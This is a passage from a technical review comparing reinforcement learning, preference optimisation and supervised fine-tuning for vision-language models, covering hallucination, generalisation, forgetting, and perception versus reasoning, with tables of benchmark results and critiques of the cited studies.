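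GRPO's large gain on NLVR2 should be interpreted with some caution. Each question asks whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true, so guessing gets about half of them right, and the model did no better than that before training or after DPO. GRPO may have taught it to compare the photographs, or only to give its answer in a form that the scorer accepts.

GRPO's rewards also did not suit the task well. They favoured responses that were about 20 tokens long, followed a set format and resembled a reference answer. A response can closely resemble the reference and still name the wrong image. Shukla and colleagues attribute the uneven results to GRPO's sensitivity to rewards and settings. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by trying other rewards.

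Their comparison of DPO with SFT is easier to interpret because both used the same chosen responses. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the average rose from 43.7% to 46.9% with SFT and to 49.0% with DPO. Training in stages can also lower the average. DPO on the simplest questions followed by DPO on comparisons between images gave 44.8%, whereas DPO on the comparisons alone gave 48.1%. Splitting training into stages did not help here, so the benefit of InternVL3.5's sequence probably comes from what its two stages do.

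### Answers with and without the image

*Staying VIGILant* (Xiao, Liu et al., 2026) argues that DPO is better suited than GRPO to reducing hallucination. A model asked about the colour of an apple may answer "red" from habit. If the apple is red, a reward for correct answers reinforces the habit. DPO works with the probabilities of fixed responses, so it can compare how likely the same response is with and without the image.

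Their method, VIGIL, adds this comparison to DPO. To hide the image, it blocks the text tokens from attending to the visual tokens in every layer and leaves the picture itself unchanged. The loss has the same form as the image loss in MDPO, with the hidden image in place of a cropped one. VIGIL multiplies it by a weight

$$\alpha = 1 - \tanh|g|$$

where $g$ is the log-probability of the preferred response with the image minus its log-probability without it. The weight is 1 when the image makes no difference, 0.24 when $g$ is 1 and 0.04 when $g$ is 2, so training concentrates on responses that the model would have given blind. One oddity of the formula is that the weight also shrinks when hiding the image makes a good response more likely, which is the case that most needs correcting.

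Xiao and colleagues compared VIGIL with a version of GRPO that rewarded correct answers on POPE. The adversarial part of POPE asks about absent objects that often appear with those in the picture. Higher is better in every column.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE, adversarial | MMHalBench score | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80.5 | 34.5 | 48.2 |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.8 | 36.8 | 48.0 |
| GRPO | 84.1 | 37.5 | 50.1 |
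| SFT, then VIGIL | 86.9 | 40.2 | 49.5 |

VIGIL did better than GRPO on both hallucination tests and slightly worse on MathVista, though the 0.6-point difference there is within the noise. GRPO beat plain DPO on all three tests, so VIGIL's lead comes from what it adds to DPO, mainly the comparison with the hidden image and rejected responses that contain plausible but false details. On the random part of POPE, VIGIL's score fell from 88.5% to 85.3% without the hidden-image comparison and to 86.5% without the harder rejected responses.

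Xiao and colleagues seem to overestimate the compute GRPO would need to make the same comparison. They say it would need much more because it would have to generate and score extra responses without the image, but a model can compute the probability of an existing rollout with the image hidden in one more pass, without generating anything. The perception-aware method of Wang, Guo and colleagues does something similar inside GRPO, using a masked image. Offline training still takes little compute. VIGIL took 13.2 GPU hours on its full set of 120,000 pairs, compared with 12.0 for plain DPO. The paper doesn't report GPU hours for its GRPO run.

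The MathVista scores in this table are also unusually low. Lau and colleagues measured 68.9% for the same model before any further training. Either the scoring here was much stricter or the SFT stage greatly reduced the model's accuracy. Either way, the ranking might change under another group's procedure.

### How far a ranking is possible

In all four studies, online training beat ordinary preference optimisation on average. GRPO outscored DPO by 1.5 to 5.9 points on TIGER's image tests, about 2.5 points in the multi-image experiment and 0.7 to 2.1 points on the three tests in the VIGIL paper. One episode of GSPO outscored MPO by 1.0 point. The agreement is somewhat convincing because the groups used different tasks and rewards.

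The evidence is still limited. The four studies compared the methods directly on only six models, none with more than about eight billion parameters, and no study gave both methods equal compute. GSPO beat MPO by one point, but it used 18 times as many GPU hours and different questions. In the original MPO experiments, changing the learning rate tenfold made a large difference, yet none of the four studies reports comparable tuning for both of its methods.

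Developers with checkable answers and plenty of compute have good reason to prefer GRPO or GSPO to DPO alone, and InternVL3.5's results are good evidence for running MPO first. We don't yet know which method would perform best on the same budget. The most informative test would be to train one model with standard GRPO and another with DPO, using pairs formed from the same kind of fresh rollouts at the same rate. If the two models scored about the same, GRPO's advantage over DPO would come from its fresh data, but if the GRPO model still scored higher, the likelier explanation would be how GRPO weights the responses.

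## Performance on unfamiliar tasks and loss of earlier skills

Most of the tests so far resemble the training questions. A model may also face changed rules or unfamiliar images, and it should keep the skills it had before training. Researchers call the loss of those skills forgetting. Many papers report that reinforcement learning handles unfamiliar tasks better than SFT and causes less forgetting, although Yu and colleagues found that SFT on image questions carried over to text slightly better than GRPO did.

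### A card game and a walk through the streets

The best-known evidence comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and changed either the rules or the scenes at test time.

In the card game, the model sees a picture of four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the rule test, the prompt gives them the values 11, 12 and 13. For an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, (10 × 3 − 6) × 1 solves the training version, while the rule test needs something like (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3. In the visual test, the rules stay the same, but a model trained on black suits sees red ones.

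In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through street-view photographs, recognising landmarks and choosing each action. It trains with compass directions such as "northeast", which the rule test replaces with relative turns such as "slightly left". For the visual test, the model trains on New York routes and then follows 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

Chu and colleagues first trained the model with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using about the same compute for each. They used PPO for the reinforcement learning, not GRPO. The table gives success rates in per cent.

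| Change at test time | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Card game, red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, relative turns (single steps) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Navigation, new cities (whole routes) | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

SFT lowered all four scores and PPO raised them, but some of the changes were small. On the new cities, the percentages correspond to 3 of 18 routes at the start, 2 after SFT and 14 after PPO. With relative turns, the score is for single steps, and neither trained model completed more than 1% of whole routes. PPO's gain on the new card values was only three points.

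The training rule never changed, so a model could do well in training by always treating a king as 10 and ignoring the prompt. PPO and SFT both trained with this fixed rule, so it cannot by itself explain why only SFT lost accuracy.

PPO had an advantage over SFT because it let the model revise a wrong equation after feedback, for up to five attempts, whereas the SFT data contained only correct first answers. In a text version of the card game, PPO improved accuracy under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten attempts allowed, but by only 0.5 points with one. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples with mistakes and feedback, again in text, and it still did worse under the new rule. In the picture version, the PPO reward included a penalty for misreading the cards, which may have contributed to the gain on red suits.

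This model needed the initial SFT stage. When Chu and colleagues ran PPO without it on the text card game, every run failed because the model wrote long, unstructured responses that the program could not score. But in the navigation task, PPO could not restore performance after too much SFT, when it started from a checkpoint that chose the right action less than 1% of the time under the new rule.

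*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) revisits these tasks and reports that reinforcement learning recovered accuracy lost during prolonged SFT but seldom beat the best earlier SFT checkpoint. On GPQA, for example, a Llama model scored 44% at its best SFT checkpoint, 32% at the end of SFT and 44% after reinforcement learning. The pattern held for both PPO and GRPO, although GRPO did better than PPO under the card game's training rule and worse under the changed rule. Stopping SFT earlier would therefore remove much of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning.

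### Removing the hard examples

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that GRPO generalises better than SFT because it filters its training data. When all the sampled answers in a group receive the same reward, they give no training signal, so GRPO learns mainly from examples of medium difficulty, while SFT learns from every example.

To test this, they gave Qwen2.5-VL models a short initial round of SFT and had them answer each training example eight times. They labelled an example easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equal numbers of each kind. One task was naming the object in an ImageNet photograph, with out-of-distribution tests on artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and unusually difficult photographs (ImageNet-A). The other was visual grounding, or drawing a box around the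 object that a phrase describes. For this task, they trained on RefCOCO and tested out-of-distribution performance on Ref-L4 and Lisa.

| SFT data for Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | RefCOCO | Ref-L4 | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial round | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 | 85.0 | 69.2 | 68.7 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 | 86.0 | 70.7 | 70.3 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 | 87.0 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
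| Hard | 85.3 | 43.2 | 34.9 | 86.5 | 69.7 | 67.7 |

Training on hard examples raised accuracy on ImageNet by 7.1 points but lowered it on ImageNet-R by 14.1. Training on examples of medium difficulty produced the same gain on ImageNet without the loss on ImageNet-R. In grounding, hard examples did little damage to this model, so the effect depends on the task.

Lu and colleagues next compared full-length training runs. GRPO and ordinary SFT used all the data. A second SFT run left out the hard examples, and a third left out both the hard and the easy ones. Each score below is the average of a task's two out-of-distribution tests.

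| Model and task | Before | SFT | GRPO | SFT, medium only | SFT, easy and medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, classification | 46.2 | 44.4 | 46.4 | 48.9 | 49.5 |
| 7B, classification | 49.2 | 44.4 | 47.5 | 49.1 | 50.2 |
| 3B, grounding | 69.1 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| 7B, grounding | 69.0 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 72.0 |

SFT without the hard examples beat GRPO by about three points in classification. In grounding, it was 0.8 points behind on the smaller model and 0.5 ahead on the larger one. The paper reports that the 7B model trained this way averaged 62.1% over all four tests, but the individual scores average 61.1%, which reduces the lead over GRPO from 2.6 points to 1.6. GRPO did not fully prevent losses in the 7B model either, as its classification average fell by 1.7 points.

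These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. When Lu and colleagues updated all the parameters, ordinary SFT reduced the 7B model's ImageNet-R score to 28.4%, while GRPO kept it at 46.7% and SFT on medium examples at 46.8%. For the 3B model, however, SFT on medium examples scored 45.0%, below GRPO's 50.6%.

The reasoning experiment gives less support to the filter explanation. A large teacher model, GLM-4.5, generated traces for school science and mathematics problems, and the trained models answered multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. The 7B model averaged 53.9% after ordinary SFT, 53.1% after GRPO and 55.3% after SFT on medium examples. The three methods ranked in the same order for the 3B model. Filtering improved SFT, but GRPO had no advantage to explain because ordinary SFT scored slightly higher even without filtering.

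The classification results show that hard examples can harm SFT. They don't show that GRPO generalises better because it concentrates on medium examples, since the best SFT runs in classification also used the easy examples, which GRPO largely ignores. On hard examples, the model failed to produce the known answer in eight attempts, so that answer was probably unlikely under the model, and SFT has to change the model a lot to make it likely. Lu and colleagues found that hard examples produced the largest gradients. Removing them therefore removes the training text least like the model's own output, as well as the most difficult questions.

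### The same filter on a model's own solutions

Chaudhry tested the filter explanation on a text-only model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using the counting problems described earlier. From a set of 100 problems of mixed difficulty, Chaudhry selected the 73 that the model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. Before training, Chaudhry registered the prediction that SFT on these 73 would recover much of GRPO's advantage if that advantage came from its choice of problems.

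The prediction failed. SFT scored 66.9% on new problems after training on the selected set and 69.6% after training on the full set, while GRPO scored 77.8% and 78.8%. Repeating an evaluation on a different machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points, so the selection probably made little difference to either method. Most of GRPO's gain came on the hardest third of the test problems, where accuracy rose from 29.0% to 58.0% after training on the full set. The SFT models scored between 23.3% and 29.7% on these problems.

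This result is compatible with the one from Lu and colleagues because the two experiments used different SFT data. Chaudhry trained the model on its own solutions, so problems it never solved contributed no text and the filter had few harmful examples to remove. Lu and colleagues used known answers from outside the model, including some it had never given. Together, the experiments suggest that filtering helps when it removes outside answers to which the model assigns very low probability, but that filtering does not explain GRPO's advantage over SFT on a model's own solutions.

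Chaudhry's main test used new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so it is weaker evidence about generalisation. The study also included a harder out-of-distribution set, with wider number ranges and more steps. But 20% to 55% of the GRPO models' responses to that set reached the length limit, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from the scores.

### Staying close to the starting model

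The rival explanation is that on-policy training changes the model less. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal report that the KL divergence between the trained and starting models, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets, regardless of the training method. They argue that on-policy reinforcement learning favours the solutions nearest to the starting model, whereas SFT can move the model arbitrarily far away.

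Suppose a model writes one correct solution to a question with probability 0.2 and a teacher's equally correct solution with probability 0.001. If training made it always write the first solution, its KL divergence from the starting model on that question would be ln(1/0.2), or 1.6, compared with ln(1/0.001), or 6.9, if it always wrote the teacher's. Reinforcement learning is much more likely to sample and strengthen the first solution, while SFT on the teacher's text trains the model towards the teacher's.

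*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested this account on text-only models. After SFT on a larger model's responses, Llama-3.1-8B gained 11.1 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on average. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method that does not compare responses within a group, learned less than GRPO but also caused little forgetting. Like GRPO, it trains on fresh text from the current model.

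It is less clear how recently the model must have generated its training text. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that SFT on correct responses from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but that forgetting was mild or absent when they collected new responses at the start of each pass over the data. They also found that KL divergence from the starting model did not always predict forgetting, so it may be only part of the explanation.

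### Jigsaw puzzles

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the on-policy account with images in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them, and trained Qwen2.5-VL to give the correct order. At first, the model solved none of the test puzzles. GRPO could still improve the model because the reward gave partial credit for each piece in the right place, so rollouts could earn different scores even when none was fully correct.

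One SFT run trained on only the correct orders, another on traces that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the answers, and a third on correct responses from the GRPO-trained model. All three runs used the same learning rate and batch size.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Jigsaw | RefCOCO | DocVQA | POPE | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 51.3 |
| GRPO | 75 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 86.0 | 50.0 |
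| SFT, answers only | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 16.3 | 22.4 |
| SFT, GPT-4o traces | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 74.1 | 46.1 |
| SFT, GRPO model's traces | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 48.8 |

All four methods taught the task but caused very different amounts of forgetting. SFT on answers alone harmed earlier skills the most, partly because it changed the format of the model's replies. When asked for a box around an object, the model often gave a bare list of numbers, as it would for a puzzle. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so a score of 16.3% is far below chance and suggests unusable replies more than lost knowledge.

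Training on traces from the GRPO model caused much less forgetting than training on traces from GPT-4o, and the starting model also assigned the GRPO traces higher probability. This favours the on-policy account, but Zhang and colleagues had kept only the 65% of puzzles that the GRPO model solved, so the data had also, in effect, been filtered by difficulty.

Another of their experiments helps separate the two explanations. They stopped GRPO after one pass over the data, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles. They then collected its traces and attached the correct answers. SFT on this text taught the task and preserved earlier skills about as well as SFT on the GRPO model's correct responses. Selecting successful responses cannot explain this, because the model had failed nearly all the puzzles. The traces' familiar wording is the more likely reason, even though their reasoning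 did not lead to the attached answers.

GRPO took 27,360 training steps, compared with 3,000 for SFT on the GRPO model's traces. Its learning rate was also one-tenth of SFT's, which may explain some of the remaining difference on RefCOCO.

### Seven tasks in a row

A deployed model may learn several tasks one after another. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven datasets in sequence, from school science to pathology images. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. Accuracy on ScienceQA, the first task, fell from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT and from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO. On MMMU, which was not in the sequence, the model scored 52.1% before training, 40.1% after SFT and 54.2% after GRPO.

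Some of GRPO's stability may reflect weaker learning, since a model that learns less from a task tends to change less. On the pathology questions, SFT raised accuracy from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO raised it only to 41.3%. But GRPO scored higher on average, at 60.0% against 54.0%, so weaker learning can't be the whole explanation.

Learning to answer geometry questions directly, without reasoning traces, probably also contributed to the loss. The model scored 37.7% on Geometry3K before training and 20.2% after SFT. It scored 38.4% after GRPO with reasoning traces and 23.8% after GRPO without them. The order of training did not cause the loss, because SFT on all seven tasks at once gave 18.1%.

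Lai and colleagues offer an explanation close to the filter account. They propose that GRPO makes few changes on examples outside the model's ability, but their test gives this little support. When they removed the examples the model never solved and then ran GRPO, average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points and final accuracy fell to 57.5%. The smaller training set may have contributed to these results, and some of the removed examples might have become solvable as the model improved.

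Removing the KL penalty had little effect on accuracy in the seven tasks, which averaged 59.5% without it, but made training unstable and lowered the POPE score with reasoning traces from 88.5% to 74.2%. GRPO therefore seems to resist forgetting for more than one reason.

### Learning rate and length of training

SFT in this sequence used ten times GRPO's learning rate, as it did in the jigsaw study. A higher rate changes the model more at each step, so some of the forgetting might come from the learning rate rather than from SFT itself.

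*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026) tests this directly by training Qwen2.5-VL to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different learning rates and lengths of training. How much SFT forgot depended strongly on these settings. High learning rates improved accuracy on the training task but caused catastrophic forgetting on other tasks, while GRPO forgot little under all the settings. The result favours the on-policy account in one respect, because GRPO avoided severe forgetting over a wider range of settings. However, a single badly chosen SFT run can greatly exaggerate the difference between the methods.

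The same study tested for lasting damage to the vision encoder. After training Qwen2-VL on a spatial task, it removed the encoder and retrained it separately. The encoder from the GRPO model did about as well as the original, but the one from the SFT model still did worse, so in this case at least, SFT had changed more than the format of the answers.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue from text-only experiments that off-policy data need not cause much forgetting. They repeated the MMLU experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B had lost so much of its earlier performance after SFT. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain, and performance on other tasks fell by almost nothing. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, a similar change lowered the score on the new task by one point but preserved nine points of earlier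 performance.

On-policy training still had an advantage on one of their tasks. They compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own responses, guided by a copy that is given the correct solution. When forgetting was limited to three points, SFT gained 7.3 points on American bar exam questions and self-distillation gained 18.5. On science and tool use, the two methods were about equal under the same limit. Self-distillation also worked over a wider range of learning rates, much as GRPO did in the CIFAR study.

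Careful training settings may not prevent forgetting when the wording of the task changes. *Fine-tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* tests vision-language models on familiar and unfamiliar combinations of images and text. A low learning rate, or fewer trainable parameters, prevented forgetting on unfamiliar images. Models still forgot how to handle unfamiliar questions about familiar kinds of image, and correcting this required mixing in other data sets and tasks. Chu and colleagues' rule tests are similar, since the pictures stay the same and the instructions change.

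Reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports severe losses when vision-language models learn a sequence of recent and varied reasoning tasks through standard reinforcement learning. It criticises earlier studies for relying on old or very similar benchmarks. Under the on-policy account, such losses would be expected if a new task requires responses far from anything the model would write, because even the nearest solution requires a large change.

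### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Difficulty, the source of the training text and the learning rate have usually varied together. A better experiment would divide image questions into those the model sometimes solves and those it never solves, then prepare two sets of traces for each group, one written by a stronger model and one by the model itself after seeing the correct answer. Researchers would train on each of the four sets at several learning rates and compare checkpoints with equal accuracy on the new task.

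If the filter account is right, the questions that the model never solves should cause more forgetting, whoever wrote the traces. If the on-policy account is right, the model's own traces should cause less forgetting even on those questions, and the KL divergence from the starting model should track the amount of forgetting. If the differences disappear once each run has a suitable learning rate, the training settings were the main cause. Running GRPO on the same questions would then show whether fresh rollouts reduce forgetting more than the model's own fixed traces do.

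## Effects on seeing and on reasoning

When a model's accuracy on visual questions rises, its perception or its reasoning may have improved. The mistakes that remain after training suggest that perception is the weaker of the two. Wang, Guo and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from a Qwen2.5-VL-3B they had trained with GRPO and traced 67% of them to perception errors, such as attaching a label to the wrong side of a figure. In *From Seeing to Thinking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge wrong answers from Qwen3-VL-8B on three sets of visual mathematics problems, and it attributed 86.9% of them to perception. This figure is rough, since a person who checked 40 of the verdicts agreed with 33.

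### Puzzles with known contents

Most benchmarks have no full record of what each image shows, so it is hard to score perception separately from reasoning. In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating images from text. In their Sudoku task, a program draws a partly filled grid with handwritten digits. In their graph colouring task, it draws seven to nine points joined by lines, and the model must colour the points with as few colours as possible so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The original grid or list of lines contains everything the model needs to read from the picture.

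The model first transcribes the image into text and then reasons from the transcript. This gives three scores:

- Perception accuracy is the share of images that the model transcribes without any mistake.
- Reasoning accuracy is the share of puzzles that the model solves when the experimenters replace its transcript with the correct one.
- End-to-end accuracy is the share that it solves using its own transcript.

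Checking each solution against the model's own transcript would have been a simpler test of reasoning, but it would have let a model score well by misreading a puzzle as an easier one, for example by missing half the lines of a graph.

Wu, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B on 2,000 examples of each task. Each example paired the correct transcript with reasoning from Qwen3-32B, a text-only model. Both models started near zero on perception and reasoning. After SFT on Sudoku, Qwen gained 43.6 points in reasoning and 9.8 in perception, while InternVL gained 44.8 in reasoning and 0.2 in perception. Qwen's end-to-end accuracy was only 6.4%, because it misread about nine in ten grids.

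The perception score counts a transcript as wrong if any of its 81 cells is misread. A model that reads each cell correctly 90% of the time would transcribe about 0.02% of grids without a mistake, and at 97% per cell it would transcribe about 8%. Qwen may therefore have become much better at reading digits while gaining only a few points. The reasoning score is also all-or-nothing, but a model can check its solution against the rules as it works. The difference in points probably exaggerates how unevenly the two skills improved, though misread grids did keep the final accuracy low.

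### Two per cent of the tokens

The transcript made up 2.2% of the training tokens in graph colouring and 2.5% in Sudoku. When Qwen was trained on graph colouring, the transcript contributed 1.3% of the loss and 8.5% of the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly it influenced the updates. SCALe addresses the similar problem of long traces outweighing answers.

To test whether this imbalance held perception back, Wu, Lin and colleagues averaged the loss separately over the transcript ($\bar{\ell}_p$) and the reasoning ($\bar{\ell}_r$) and combined the two:

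$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\bar{\ell}_p + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{\ell}_r$$

Ordinary SFT corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.02. When $\lambda$ is 0.2, each transcript token in graph colouring counts about 11 times as much as a reasoning token. Raising $\lambda$ improved perception but weakened reasoning, because training length was fixed. A moderate increase gave the highest end-to-end accuracy.

The best setting differed between models and tasks, so they also tried NGDiff, a method that sets the weight afresh for each batch from the gradients $g_p$ and $g_r$ of the two parts:

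$$\lambda = \frac{1/\lVert g_p \rVert}{1/\lVert g_p \rVert + 1/\lVert g_r \rVert}$$

If the transcript's gradient is three times as large as the reasoning's, the transcript gets a weight of 0.25 and the reasoning 0.75, so both contribute equally to the update. The table gives end-to-end accuracies in per cent.

| SFT loss | Qwen, graph colouring | InternVL, graph colouring | Qwen, Sudoku | InternVL, Sudoku |
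|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.8 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Best fixed weight | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| Dynamic weight (NGDiff) | 25.0 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 19.0 |

Changing only the weights at least roughly doubled accuracy in every case, which is good evidence that the imbalance was limiting the models' accuracy. The fixed-weight scores may be slightly too high because they are the best of five settings, but NGDiff did at least as well without choosing among settings. The models trained for only about two passes over the data, and longer training might narrow the gap. The trade-off between perception and reasoning persisted when the models first had SFT on transcripts alone, so a weak starting point does not seem to explain it.

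### What the reward depends on

Wu, Lin and colleagues started reinforcement learning from SFT checkpoints with similar perception and reasoning accuracy. They trained Qwen with GRPO and InternVL with GSPO, rewarding correct solutions. Reasoning again improved more than perception in all four cases. In Qwen's graph-colouring run, the transcript's share of the tokens shrank further, from 2.2% to 1.5%.

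On graph colouring, however, giving the transcript more weight lowered accuracy. With ordinary GRPO, Qwen reached 22.6% in perception and 18.8% end to end. Perception accuracy fell to 15.4% with $\lambda$ at 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, it fell to 2.2%, and end-to-end accuracy fell to 13.2%.

The likely cause is that all tokens in a GRPO response share the same advantage. If a model reads a puzzle correctly in five of ten rollouts but solves it in only one of those five, the other four correct transcripts receive the same penalty as the five incorrect ones. Increasing the weight on transcript tokens amplifies this misleading signal.

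Wu, Lin and colleagues measured how closely the reward tracks correct perception and correct reasoning, using 2,500 rollouts for each model and task. The reward's correlation with correct perception was only 0.34 to 0.43, compared with 0.65 to 1.00 for correct reasoning. The second range may be inflated because, for this measurement, they checked the reasoning against the model's own transcript. A misread Sudoku often has no solution, so the reasoning can seldom count as correct unless the transcript is also correct. This does not affect the weak correlation with perception, which is the more important result for training.

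They then added perception to the reward, with weight $\alpha$ on perception and $1-\alpha$ on the final solution. The table gives end-to-end accuracy in per cent, with results for the best non-zero $\alpha$ in the last row.

| Reward | Qwen, graph colouring | InternVL, graph colouring | Qwen, Sudoku | InternVL, Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
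| Solution only | 18.8 | 20.6 | 50.6 | 40.2 |
| Solution and perception | 22.4 | 22.6 | 56.6 | 38.6 |

The perception reward helped in three of four cases, by at most 6.0 points. Most of these scores come from single runs on 500 puzzles. When Wu, Lin and colleagues repeated one of the Sudoku runs five times, the scores averaged 54.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0, so the smaller differences could be noise.

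The middle row also shows that a model can perceive well even when only the solution is rewarded. A model can rarely solve a Sudoku it has misread, so Qwen must have been reading about half the grids correctly by the end of that run.

Most real training sets have no correct transcripts to compare with, so developers need a substitute. Scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image, had a correlation of at most 0.08 with true perception accuracy, probably because one wrong digit barely changes the overall match. Developers can also hide the image, have the model solve the puzzle from its own transcript and reward the transcript if it succeeds. This method gave correlations of 0.32 to 0.47 with one attempt and 0.66 to 0.71 with four. Comparing the transcript with one from Gemini 3 Flash worked best, at 0.72 to 0.96. When used as a reward for Qwen on graph colouring, this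 comparison raised end-to-end accuracy from 18.8% to 21.0%, close to the 22.4% reached when the reward used the true contents.

On ordinary benchmarks, the same remedies brought smaller gains. Wu, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on a public data set that separates image descriptions from reasoning. Compared with ordinary SFT, NGDiff raised the score on HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, from 61.2% to 64.5%. It raised MMMU-Pro from 22.6% to 23.9% and left the vision-heavy parts of MathVerse at 27.4%. In reinforcement learning, adding a larger Qwen model's assessment of the descriptions to the reward raised MathVerse from 27.4% to 28.7% and MMMU-Pro from 24.2% to 25.1%, with no change on HallusionBench. Differences this small could be noise, and these tests cannot show whether the gains came from better perception.

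### Which layers change

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, looked for the same division in larger published models. Three projects, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1, had each trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, and had released the model from each stage. Li, Li and Zhou scored them on three measures:

- "Vision" counts questions that the model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black image in its place.
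- "Vision-to-reasoning" counts questions that it answers correctly both with the image and with a black image plus a written description.
- "Reasoning" is accuracy on mathematics problems in text.

| Model | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38 | 46 | 63 |
| OpenMMReasoner, SFT | 47 | 55 | 78 |
| OpenMMReasoner, SFT then RL | 42 | 61 | 78 |
| MMR1, SFT | 44 | 46 | 60 |
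| MMR1, SFT then RL | 50 | 54 | 62 |
| ReVisual-R1, SFT | 40 | 56 | 81 |
| ReVisual-R1, SFT then RL | 35 | 59 | 88 |

Reinforcement learning raised the vision-to-reasoning score in all three projects but lowered the vision score in two. SFT raised the vision score every time. The scores are whole numbers, so the samples probably had about 100 questions each. If so, the noise would be around five points, and few of the individual changes would be reliable.

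The measures are also not fully independent. A model that learns to guess more answers from the question alone gets a lower vision score even if it sees as well as before, because those questions no longer require the image. Better reasoning can also raise the vision-to-reasoning score without changing how the model uses the image.

Li, Li and Zhou divided the language model's 28 layers into early, middle and late thirds. To find where the untrained model uses visual information, they took pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as a printed word or the number of objects. They replaced the visual tokens of one image with those of the other in one layer at a time and checked whether the answer changed. Recognising objects depended mainly on early layers, while reading text, counting and locating objects depended on early and middle ones. To find where the model reasons, they skipped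 single layers while it solved mathematics problems in text. Skipping late layers harmed its performance most.

They then compared the parameters before and after each training stage and found that both SFT and reinforcement learning changed the middle layers most. In the middle and late layers, reinforcement learning concentrated its changes in fewer directions, which suggests more targeted adjustments. The trained models also attended more to the visual tokens in these layers while reasoning, much as TIGER's models did after GRPO.

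Li, Li and Zhou tested the effect of these changes by copying layers from each reinforcement-learning model into the corresponding SFT model. When they copied the middle and late layers, vision-to-reasoning scores rose by 3 to 5 points and reasoning scores by 1 to 4, while vision scores fell in two of the three projects. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly refines the middle and late layers, improving reasoning and its link to vision.

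The evidence for the late layers is weaker than that for the middle layers. Copying the early and middle layers instead raised vision-to-reasoning scores by 2 to 8 points and never lowered reasoning scores. One hybrid from the MMR1 project, with only its early layers copied, scored 79% on reasoning, although neither of its parent models exceeded 62%. This outlier suggests that noise or answer format strongly affected some scores.

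A final experiment repeated OpenMMReasoner's reinforcement learning with one third of the layers frozen. The SFT model scored 26% on reasoning here, compared with 78% in the earlier table, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

| Training | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| RL on all layers | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| RL, early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
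| RL, middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| RL, late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

With its late layers frozen, the model kept six of the eight points gained on vision-to-reasoning and all eight on reasoning, although Li, Li and Zhou write that freezing these layers eliminates the improvements. The results better support the narrower claim that the early layers do not need to change, since freezing them did not lower performance on any of the three measures.

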